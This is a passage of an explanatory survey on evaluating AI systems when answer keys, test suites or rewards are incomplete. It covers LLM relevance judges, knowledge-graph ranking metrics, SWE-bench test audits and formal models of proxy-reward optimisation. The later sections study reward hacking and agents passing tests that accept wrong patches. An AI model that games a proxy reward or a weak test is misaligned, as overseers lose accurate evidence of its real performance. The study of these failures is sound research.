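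Those rankings used one judge for every document. Using a model to judge only the documents that people left unjudged is riskier, because a new system has more of them than the systems that contributed to the pool. If the model is more lenient than the people were, the new system gains an advantage instead of the penalty it had before. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues saw this kind of distortion with GPT-3.5. The more unjudged documents a system had, the further its rank moved from the correct one. They recommend using GPT-3.5 to judge the whole pool again instead of adding its labels to human ones.

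When Llama 3.1 filled in the missing labels in the same experiment, systems stayed close to their correct ranks. This is puzzling because, with similar prompts, Llama's labels had barely agreed with the human ones (2 to 6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement), while GPT-3.5's had reached 21 to 29. A model can preserve the ranking without labeling the documents correctly, so evaluators should check some of the labels as well as the final ranking.

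Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, tested a split in which people judge the top three documents from each system and a small Llama model judges ranks four to ten. They measured, on a scale where 1 is perfect, how well the resulting labels preserved correct conclusions about which systems differ significantly.

| Collection | Human labels only | Model fills the gaps, no examples | Model fills the gaps, three relevant examples |
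|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| TREC-8 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

On all three collections, filling the gaps without examples was worse than leaving them. With three relevant documents from the human-judged set as examples, it was much better on the two collections of short passages but still worse on TREC-8, whose documents are long. Otero and Parapar got better results on long documents by having one model describe what counts as relevant to the topic and giving that description to the judging model.

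A language model is therefore a reasonable assessor when it judges every system's documents, people have checked a sample from the same collection, and none of the competing systems uses a similar model to rank its results. An evaluator who cannot meet those conditions is better off reporting bounds on the scores.

### Missing facts in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as a link from the 1956 Summer Olympics to swimming. Because these graphs are incomplete, researchers build programs that suggest missing links. To test a program, they hide some known links and check how highly it ranks them among all its suggestions. Any suggestion that is not in the original graph counts as wrong, even if it is true.

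The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. Each answer in the key scores 1 divided by its rank, so an answer in fifth place scores 1/5, and the MRR is the average of these scores. Testers ignore other known answers when they work out a rank, so that correct answers do not lower each other's ranks.

In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) asked one such program which sports were included in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The key listed swimming and sailing, and the program ranked both fifth, for an MRR of 0.20. It ranked water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping above them, and all four were part of those Games. Yang and colleagues checked the top 30 suggestions and found six correct answers missing from the key. With all eight answers in the key, six rank first, one third and one fourth, and the MRR rises to (6 + 1/3 +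 1/4)/8 = 0.82.

Yang and colleagues then worked out what such omissions do to the score in general. Suppose a query has N right answers, each missing from the key with probability β. The program recognises each right answer with probability ℓ, which represents its true strength, and places everything it recognises at the top in random order. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a listed answer that the program recognises. Only recognised answers that are missing from the key can push it down. If there are m of these, its rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to m + 1.
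2. Its average reciprocal rank is therefore (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m+1)) / (m+1). For large m, this is close to (ln m + 0.577)/m.
3. On average, m is about ℓβN, which gives (ln(ℓβN) + 0.577)/(ℓβN).
4. The program recognises a listed answer with probability ℓ, and an answer it fails to recognise ranks so low that it adds almost nothing. Multiplying by ℓ cancels the ℓ in the denominator.

The more careful version in the paper is

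MRR ≈ [ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577] / [β(N + 1)]

A stronger program recognises more of the listed answers, but also more of the missing ones, which push the listed ones down the ranking. These effects nearly cancel, so the MRR depends on the program's strength only through a logarithm. With 43 right answers per query and 35% of them missing from the key, the formula gives a perfect program an MRR of about 0.22. A program that recognises 70% of right answers gets 0.19, and one that recognises half gets 0.17. With a complete key, the scores would be close to 1.00, 0.70 and 0.50.

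When scores are this compressed, chance can easily put the weaker program ahead. Under the same conditions, it takes at least 1,140 test queries to rank programs with strengths of 0.70 and 0.75 with at most a 5% risk of getting the order wrong. If the strengths differ by only 0.01, it takes 28,500.

More queries do not help if the omissions are related to what a program is good at. For example, if people have already used one type of program to extend a graph, the key is more likely to include links that this type finds easily than links it misses. Similar programs will then score higher than other programs that are equally strong. Search systems that contributed to a pool have the same advantage over new systems.

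To compare reported scores with true ones, Yang and colleagues needed a graph with nothing missing. They generated an artificial family tree with 6,004 people and other entities and 192,532 facts, all derivable by rule, and then hid some of the facts. They trained 18 versions of four types of program. As these improved, their scores on the incomplete key flattened out as predicted, and some stronger versions scored lower than weaker ones. Measures that put less emphasis on the top few ranks reduced both problems. Yang and colleagues suggest using them to check the MRR rather than replace it, because people who use search results care most about the top ranks. The mathematics depends on queries having many right answers, so it has little bearing on questions with only one, such as a person's birthplace.

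Researchers still use the closed-world method. *HyGRAIL* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for undiscovered links between materials, properties and uses. Its tests count links already reported in the literature as right and, for each of these, count 20 randomly chosen unreported pairs as wrong. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an unreported link is not necessarily false. Most random pairs are probably false, so the method is tolerable for measuring whether the system can recover known links. But if the system proposed a real link that nobody had published, the test would count it as a mistake, even though finding such links is the system's purpose.

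### When none of the options is right

Multiple-choice tests avoid unlisted answers by supplying the full list of options, and the right answer is nearly always among them. In actual use it may not be, as when a customer's message fits none of the categories in a bank's help menu. Accuracy on these tests does not measure how a system would handle such a message.

*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested how models respond when the right option is deleted. On simple questions about children's stories, GPT-4o scored 98.7% with the right option present. With that option deleted, it correctly chose "none-of-them" 80% of the time when that was offered, but gave an acceptable response only 41% of the time when nothing hinted that every option might be wrong. Four people who took a smaller version of the test scored 100%, 96% and 93% in the same three conditions. When GPT-4o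 had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, its accuracy fell from 69% to between 2 and 6% when the right category was removed. The paper proposes averaging accuracy with and without the right option, which gives GPT-4o 83% and people 98% on the story questions.

Those models date from mid-2024. More recently, in *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models for facts about 100 things that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events. The prompt told the models to return an empty list for any subject they did not know, so every fact they returned was an error. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of the 100 subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. The task is different, so these figures do not measure progress since 2024, but they show that models still often supply an answer where none is right. A benchmark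 can test for this with little extra work by including some questions with no right option and reporting those results separately.

Conversely, a model can give a right answer in a form that the scoring program cannot match to any option. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had eight small models reason in free text before answering a general-knowledge test. A program that searched for phrases such as "the answer is" found no answer in 8.2% of the replies. Average accuracy was 57.6% when scored with this program and 60.3% when scored with a language model trained to extract answers from the same replies. Telling the models to answer in a fixed format nearly eliminated these extraction failures but also lowered accuracy, apparently because the models reasoned less.

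### Questions that nobody thought to ask

A benchmark measures only what its designers chose to ask, even if its answer key is perfect. A model may know many things the questions don't cover, or answer the questions well and know little else. Giordano and Razniewski call this availability bias, and they propose open knowledge evaluation as a remedy. The tester asks the model for everything it knows about Martin Luther King, for example, rather than for his date of birth, and then checks its statements.

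The BeQu benchmark covers 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. Each subject comes with its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, from which a language model extracted an average of 110 short factual statements. The tested model returns its own list of statements about the subject, and a second language model compares the two sets. Precision is the share of the tested model's statements that the documents support. Recall is the share of the reference statements that follow from the tested model's list. The comparison has three possible verdicts: supported, contradicted and neutral, which covers statements the documents do not settle.

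Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models in September and October 2026, on a sample of 500 subjects.

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 34.9 |

No model had a recall above 35%, and none had both the highest precision and the highest recall. GPT-5 Nano would score very well on precision alone because it gives so few answers. Recall also depended on how often a model answered at all. When Claude Opus 4.6 moved from low to high reasoning effort, its recall rose from 17% to 31% and its precision fell from 85% to 77%, largely because it returned far fewer empty lists. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect reflects caution about discussing individuals more than a lack of knowledge.

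The method removes the fixed list of questions but still relies on an incomplete record. Only supported statements count towards precision, so a true statement that is missing from the documents lowers the score as much as a false one. This probably happens often, because in a check on 100 subjects, 20 documents contained only 41% of the information in a set of 200. Since the judge separates neutral from contradicted statements, BeQu could instead report a lower bound that counts only supported statements and an upper bound that also counts neutral ones. The judge also makes mistakes, and its labels matched human labels on 80% of a sample of 200 statements.

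Recall is low partly because the prompt suggests that 5 or 10 facts may be enough for a less popular subject. Changing the suggested numbers moved GPT-5.4's recall between about 21% and 27%, so the wording does not explain most of the shortfall. BeQu also includes only subjects with a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so it does not measure what models know about more obscure ones.

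## Checking whether a test suite matches the task

Unlike an answer key, a test suite can accept any correct program, but only if its tests match the task description. Audits of SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, have found many tasks where they don't.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. For each task, someone had reported a problem in a written "issue", and a developer had solved it with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that came with tests. An AI agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change, called a patch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), two groups of tests then decide the grade:

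1. Some tests fail on the old code and must begin to pass. They show whether the patch solves the problem.
2. Other tests pass on the old code and must keep passing. They show whether the patch has broken anything else.

A patch has to pass every test in both groups, and the agent never sees any of them.

The developers wrote the new tests to confirm one fix, but SWE-bench uses them to judge every possible fix. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue reports that the library ignores a setting called `copy`. An agent might reasonably make the setting work. But the developers had decided to phase it out, and their test requires a warning in the exact words they chose after a discussion the agent cannot read.

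OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and discarded any task in which at least one reviewer reported a serious fault. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI kept 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, which had scored 16% on the original benchmark, scored 33.2% on the new one. The review form had severity scales for overly strict tests and vague descriptions, but only a free-text box for reporting tests that were too easy to pass.

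### Four mismatches between task and tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorted the mismatches into four types.

| Mismatch | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests enforce details that the task leaves open | The tests call a function by a name that the task never mentions | False rejection |
| An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | The task describes one bug, and the tests cover three | False rejection |
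| Low-coverage tests check too little of what the task requests | The tests for a new cache cover only its error handling, so a cache that stores nothing passes | False acceptance |
| A misleading prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | The task specifies one type of input, and the tests supply another | False rejection |

The cache and input examples come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of a later benchmark. A misleading prompt can also cause false acceptance, because a patch that doesn't follow the instructions may happen to pass the tests.

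Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts overlap because in both cases the tests check a requirement that the prompt doesn't state. An author can fix either problem by loosening the tests or adding the requirement to the prompt. OpenAI first blamed the missing requirements on the tests, which it called "wide", and later on the prompt. Low coverage is the reverse problem, where the prompt states a requirement that the tests don't check. A benchmark author therefore has to look for missing requirements in both the prompt and the tests.

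### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Of all the tasks audited, 35.5% had tests that were too strict, 18.8% had tests that checked functions the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

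One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of the code's structure. The issue is a request for these diagrams to show type hints, which record what kind of data a variable holds. The developer's fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import this function by name, although it doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem using a different function name, the import fails and the tests stop before checking any diagrams.

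The example of wide tests comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, if a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, then 0 is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. The original pull request fixed this problem and two others that the issue doesn't mention, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

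The 59.4% figure refers only to the 138 audited tasks. It corresponds to 82 faulty tasks (49 narrow, 26 wide and 7 other), which make up 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The audit did not cover the other 362, so without further assumptions the share of faulty tasks could be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%. The share whose tests unfairly reject solutions is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, because o3 solved those 362 tasks consistently.

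Choosing tasks that a strong model fails also makes unfair tests look more common than they are. Suppose that 10 tasks in a benchmark of 100 have tests that no ordinary solution can pass. An agent that solves 45 of the other 90 fails 55 tasks, and the unfair tests cause 18% of these failures. A better agent that solves 80 of the 90 fails only 20 tasks on the same benchmark, and the unfair tests cause half of them.

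Sampling from failures also hides tests that accept bad work. If a test suite lets wrong patches through, a model will tend to pass it, and the task won't enter the sample. OpenAI's February categories did not include low coverage. The audit provided good evidence that SWE-bench Verified rejected some correct patches, but little evidence of how many wrong patches it accepted.

A pass on an unfair test can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software, and that helped it pass.

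### Audits of all 500 tasks

In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) compared the issue with the pull request for every task in SWE-bench Verified and found a mismatch in 68 of them (13.6%). In 22 of these, the pull request did more than the issue required, as the sympy one did. The mismatch rate was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, and 5.7% among tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. An audit of only the 34 unsolved tasks would therefore have found about three times the rate for the full set.

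In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overly strict only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier human reviews had classified, this procedure caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%) in SWE-bench Verified.

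To see whether the flags mattered, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. 61% now passed. But a weaker test will pass more patches even if the original was fair. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed. So some of the 61% are probably wrong patches that passed only because the test was weaker. If all of the 61% were correct, each of the 30 best submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks.

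The two figures differ because the studies define faults differently. Wang and colleagues counted several pull request faults that don't necessarily make a test unfair, such as a fix that needed later repairs. They found only one task whose tests required exact wording absent from the issue. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if even one reasonable fix would fail its tests, and their count includes some tasks that nearly every agent passes. The tests for a task they flagged may still grade most patches correctly.

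### Looking at the patches that passed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI agents. METR (2026) estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. The estimate adjusts for their strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the original human fixes. But many of the rejections were for poor style, which SWE-bench isn't meant to measure. A patch rejected for style is a false acceptance only if a pass is supposed to mean "ready to merge". The maintainers also rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, and those are false acceptances whatever a pass is supposed to mean.

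METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject correct work, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had wrongly rejected a particular patch, and many failed patches are wrong. METR also did not choose the patches at random, and even in a random sample, one issue in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly a fifth.

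*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. A language model searched each patch for a broken requirement and wrote a test to expose it. The test counted only if the original developer's fix passed it, the agent's patch failed it, and a second model agreed that the task description required the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified twice and passed 805 times. Yao and colleagues found violations in 61 of those passes (7.6%). Counting them as failures lowers the model's score from 80.5% to 74.4%. Because the model attempted each task only twice, these 61 passes came from at least 31 tasks.

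The same benchmark therefore has both types of error, and they push scores in opposite directions. Correcting only the unfair failures would make the scores too high.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI's February post recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part contains 731 tasks in several programming languages. Each task comes with a written list of requirements, which should leave fewer requirements unstated. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the recommendation lasted five months. In July, OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

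This time an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final judgement, which classed 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, and their reviews classed 249 as broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark, which OpenAI summarised as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures leave out any faults in those tasks.

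The agent-assisted review and the engineers disagreed most about low coverage. The review found it in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), while it was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% (about 69 tasks). The difference may be partly because a reviewer needs only one reasonable solution that fails to decide that a test is too strict, but has to think of what the tests don't check to decide that they cover too little.

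Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, the other 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low coverage can account for at most 69 of these, which leaves at least 36 that were broken in some other way. The model may have passed those by guessing what the tests required, inferring it from the surrounding code or remembering it.

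Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, responded in October 2026 with a second version, built with another AI company, Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which left 642. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but that figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. About half of the 480 had problems with the grading software or its setup, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when only a few were relevant. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement the task text did not state.

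One such task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the program should use the name of the application's folder. Agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". Dan and colleagues added the missing detail to the instructions, and all five systems they tried then solved the task, which none had solved before. The team never changed a test to suit the instructions, and they discarded a task if the only remedy was to describe how the original developer had written the code. Instructions can also include too much detail, and in 22 tasks the main fault was that they gave away part of the solution or the tests.

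The best system scores 99.4% on the new version. This is strong evidence that few tasks still reject correct work, but it is no evidence about false acceptance, because very weak tests would also produce scores near 100%. Dan and colleagues ran four agent setups on every task, but checked those runs only for reasonable patches that the tests had rejected. They searched for weak tests mainly by comparing the instructions with the tests.

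Estimates of low coverage in the original SWE-Bench Pro depend heavily on what people examined.

| Auditor | Material examined | Tasks with low-coverage tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | 286 flagged tasks | About 30 (4%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | 286 flagged tasks | About 69 (9%) |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 tasks | 34 (5%) |
| Yao and colleagues | 751 passing patches | At least 110 (15%) |

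The last row follows from Yao and colleagues' finding that 219 of 751 passing patches (29.2%) violated a requirement, again with two attempts per task. Language models made those judgements, some of which may be wrong. Dan and colleagues counted each task only under its main fault, which lowers their count. Still, as expected, the audit that started from passing patches found the most weak tests.

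How often a benchmark has such faults seems to depend on how it was built. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, searched several coding benchmarks for tests that rely on names, file paths or exact text missing from the task description. Where the descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, a third or more of the tasks had this problem. The problem was almost absent where someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests.

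### Running an audit

An auditor should start by randomly sampling both passing and failing patches. For example, if an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, engineers could review 50 patches from each group.

| Grade from the tests | Tasks | Wrong grades in the sample | Estimated wrong grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 400 | 5 of 50 | 40 |
| Fail | 100 | 20 of 50 | 40 |

The corrected score is 400 − 40 + 40 = 400 tasks, so it stays at 80% even though the tests misgraded about 80 patches. Reviewing only failures would have raised the score to 88%, and reviewing only passes would have lowered it to 72%. The estimated false-rejection rate is 40 of 400 good patches, or 10%, and the estimated false-acceptance rate is 40 of 100 bad ones, or 40%. Each reviewed pass represents eight tasks and each reviewed failure represents two, so any extra effort should go into reviewing passes.

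Reviewers should judge each task before they see anyone else's opinion. OpenAI's engineers did this for SWE-Bench Pro, forming their own view before they read the automatic analysis. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have led them to expect faults. Including unflagged tasks would have shown how often reviewers call a sound task faulty and how many faults the filter missed.

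How many reviewers must agree depends on the purpose. In 2024, OpenAI removed a task if any one of three reviewers objected to it. That rule is sensible for building a benchmark, where losing a sound task does little harm, but it is a poor way to estimate how many tasks are faulty. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of sound tasks, the rule would discard 27% of them. Aggarwal and Hu found that one of their two models flagged 18% of sound tasks when used alone, compared with 4% when both had to agree.

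The hardest judgement is whether a detail is truly missing or just left to the programmer's common sense. Aggarwal and Hu ask reviewers to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task but have not seen the tests or the original fix. If some reasonable correct fix would fail, the tests are too strict. A careful developer would infer a standard type of error message, for example. But in one task from Django, a web framework, a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year, and the test requires the repaired field to return exactly "0-0-0". The issue doesn't specify what to return, and the field already handled other invalid dates by returning what the user had entered, so a developer who followed that convention would fail the test.

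Reviewers need access to the project's code to make this distinction, since nearby code often settles what the description leaves open. OpenAI's investigating agents had that access for SWE-Bench Pro, but Aggarwal and Hu's models did not, so some of their flags may be mistaken. Dan and colleagues checked their corrected instructions more directly, by having an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution write a program from the new text. They accepted the correction only if that program passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the text is sufficient for at least one competent reader, though another might still read it differently.

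Finally, the audit needs its own completeness statement. For its February audit, OpenAI would state that engineers reviewed 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them, and found 82 faulty. It would also state that the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks or measure how often the tests accepted wrong patches. The auditor should also publish the verdict on each task. OpenAI released its reviewers' labels in 2024, and Aggarwal and Hu later used them to check their own method. Ganhotra notes that for the two 2026 audits, OpenAI published its findings but not the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't use its verdicts to recalculate a model's score without the faulty tasks.

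## What optimisation does to qualities the reward leaves out

An audit covers a fixed set of outputs, but training changes what a model outputs, so the harm from an incomplete reward also depends on how far training goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled this process mathematically.

### The model

The model describes the world with L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something people care about. It has four parts:

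- True utility is how good a state of the world is for people. It rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The proxy reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those.
- A resource constraint limits which states are possible. Every attribute uses up resources, so past some point more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor, which is the lowest value it can take.

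The system moves the world through possible states and pushes the proxy towards its highest attainable value. The model includes no other assumptions about the system's route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents as A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only A + B.

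Suppose, for illustration, that the service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and no attribute can fall below zero. Neither assumption comes from the paper.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

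The proxy rises throughout, but utility peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting value. Utility rises during the first two-thirds of the proxy's rise, so anyone who tested the service then would conclude that A + B was a good proxy. Utility falls by almost 2 points as the proxy gains its last 0.14 points.

Each further cut to C allows a smaller increase in A, because each quality uses an amount of the budget equal to its square. At the start, cutting C from 7 to 6 frees 13 units, while raising A from 1 to 2 uses only 3. Near the end, cutting C from 1 to 0 frees one unit, which raises A only from 7 to about 7.07.

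### What the theorems prove

By Theorem 1, if optimisation of a proxy settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor there. Suppose diversity, an omitted attribute, were still above its floor. The system could cut diversity slightly without lowering the proxy and use the freed resources to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

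This doesn't yet mean that people are worse off, since the floors might be harmless. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be made arbitrarily large. For each utility level u, there is a set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u, ignoring the floors. The condition is that every such set is compact, which means that it includes its boundary and that moving far enough in any direction either violates the resource constraint or lowers utility below u.

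If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof runs as follows:

1. Because the set of affordable states with utility of at least u is compact, the proxy has a highest value on it. Call this value P.
2. At the state where the proxy equals P, lower an omitted attribute a little and spend the freed resources on a listed one. The proxy is now above P. This step needs a floor low enough to leave room for the cut.
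3. Any affordable state with a proxy above P must have a utility below u, because P was the highest proxy among states with a utility of u or more.
4. A system that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum will pass P, and utility will then be below u.

The theorem also works in reverse. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy can be raised by some route that does not lower utility in this way.

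The content example can't illustrate an unlimited loss because its loss stops at 14.1. A negative number has a positive square, so pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a better example, in which the attributes are happiness (x) and beauty (y), utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Neth sets the floor at zero, and the other rows below show what happens if beauty can fall further.

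| Floor for y | Final x | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Compactness holds in every row, but the size of the loss depends on the floor. With a floor of zero, there may be no loss. Optimising x lowers utility for someone who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but raises it slightly for someone who starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

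### When the guarantee of loss fails

A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, which covers AI safety research, gives a plain version of some assumptions that guarantee compactness. The cost and value of each attribute must not depend on the levels of the others, each extra unit must cost at least some fixed amount, and the value of each extra unit must fall steadily towards zero.

That last assumption fails if utility and the constraint are both linear, because the tenth unit of an attribute is then worth as much as the first. In Neth's example, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. For each unit of x it gives up, the system can add one unit of y, which is worth twice as much. With a floor of 0 for x, the system ends at (0, 5) with a utility of 10. With a floor of −10, it ends at (−10, 15) with a utility of 20. Lowering the floor improves the outcome, and the best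 state for the proxy is also the best state for people.

A proxy can still be unsafe even when a loss isn't guaranteed. If the designer of the same system had chosen x as the proxy, with a floor of −10 for y, the system would end at (15, −10) with a utility of −5. The result now depends on whether the reward includes the more valuable attribute.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below −10, for instance, then every feasible state has a utility of at least −10, and those states extend without bound as the attributes fall. But an incomplete proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

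Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. If the condition holds, Theorem 1 implies that optimisation that settles must end in a state worse than today's.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the content example, a service with no diversity could still reach a utility of 17.3 by setting the other three attributes to 5.77. That beats the starting value of 16, so Actual Balance fails for diversity, and it fails for well-being in the same way. But optimising A + B still lowers utility to 14.1, because it removes both diversity and well-being. For optimisation to leave utility below its starting value, it is enough that the best possible state with every omitted attribute at its floor is worse than the present state.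 A designer can check a draft reward by asking whether high scores on the attributes it includes could make up for all the others being as bad as possible.

Neth also defines the loss from an incomplete proxy as the highest possible utility minus the utility that the proxy leads to. Here the loss is 20 − 14.1, or about 5.9. Measuring and optimising all four attributes is worthwhile if the effort would reduce utility by less than that.

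### Do the omitted qualities compete for resources?

The theorems assume that reducing an attribute the reward omits always frees something useful. In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, leaving the vase intact slows the robot only if the vase is in its way. If the vase stands in a corner, the robot gains nothing by breaking it.

Sometimes the same work improves both a quality the reward includes and one it leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the example of reasoning effort that makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so rewarding accuracy also helps coherence. They conclude that such links reduce the neglect of omitted qualities but eliminate it only when the links are perfect.

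Their model also drops the assumption that the system cares only about the proxy. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what the designer really wants. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers only one, the two influences have equal weight, and the level of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of effort would be best, but the agent spends 80% on the evaluated quality and 20% on the other, which lowers total quality by about 5%. The omitted quality falls, though not to its minimum, which is where it ends up in Theorem 1.

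Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If every pair creates one new quality to check, 10 tools have 55 qualities (10 for single tools and 45 for pairs) and 100 tools have 5,050. A team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. One end-to-end score could cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang object that a single number controls only one dimension of quality, but this seems mistaken, because coverage depends on which qualities affect the score. The designer's true objective in their model is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would not neglect any quality.

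The original model also assumes that people always want more of every attribute. Neth points out that the proof of Theorem 1 uses only the shape of the proxy and the constraint, so it does not depend on this assumption. If people stop caring about extra diversity above a level of 4, cutting it from 7 to 4 does no harm, but nothing in the proxy makes the system stop there. If an omitted attribute has no value, like the electricity that the robot's designer decided to ignore, reducing it to its minimum is harmless.

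The proxy is assumed to always reward more of what it lists. A designer could break this assumption by capping the reward at A + B = 10, which would remove the system's incentive to go past the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5). But (5, 5, 0, 0) would earn the same reward with a utility of only 10, so the cap wouldn't protect the omitted attributes.

### Optimisation with a limit

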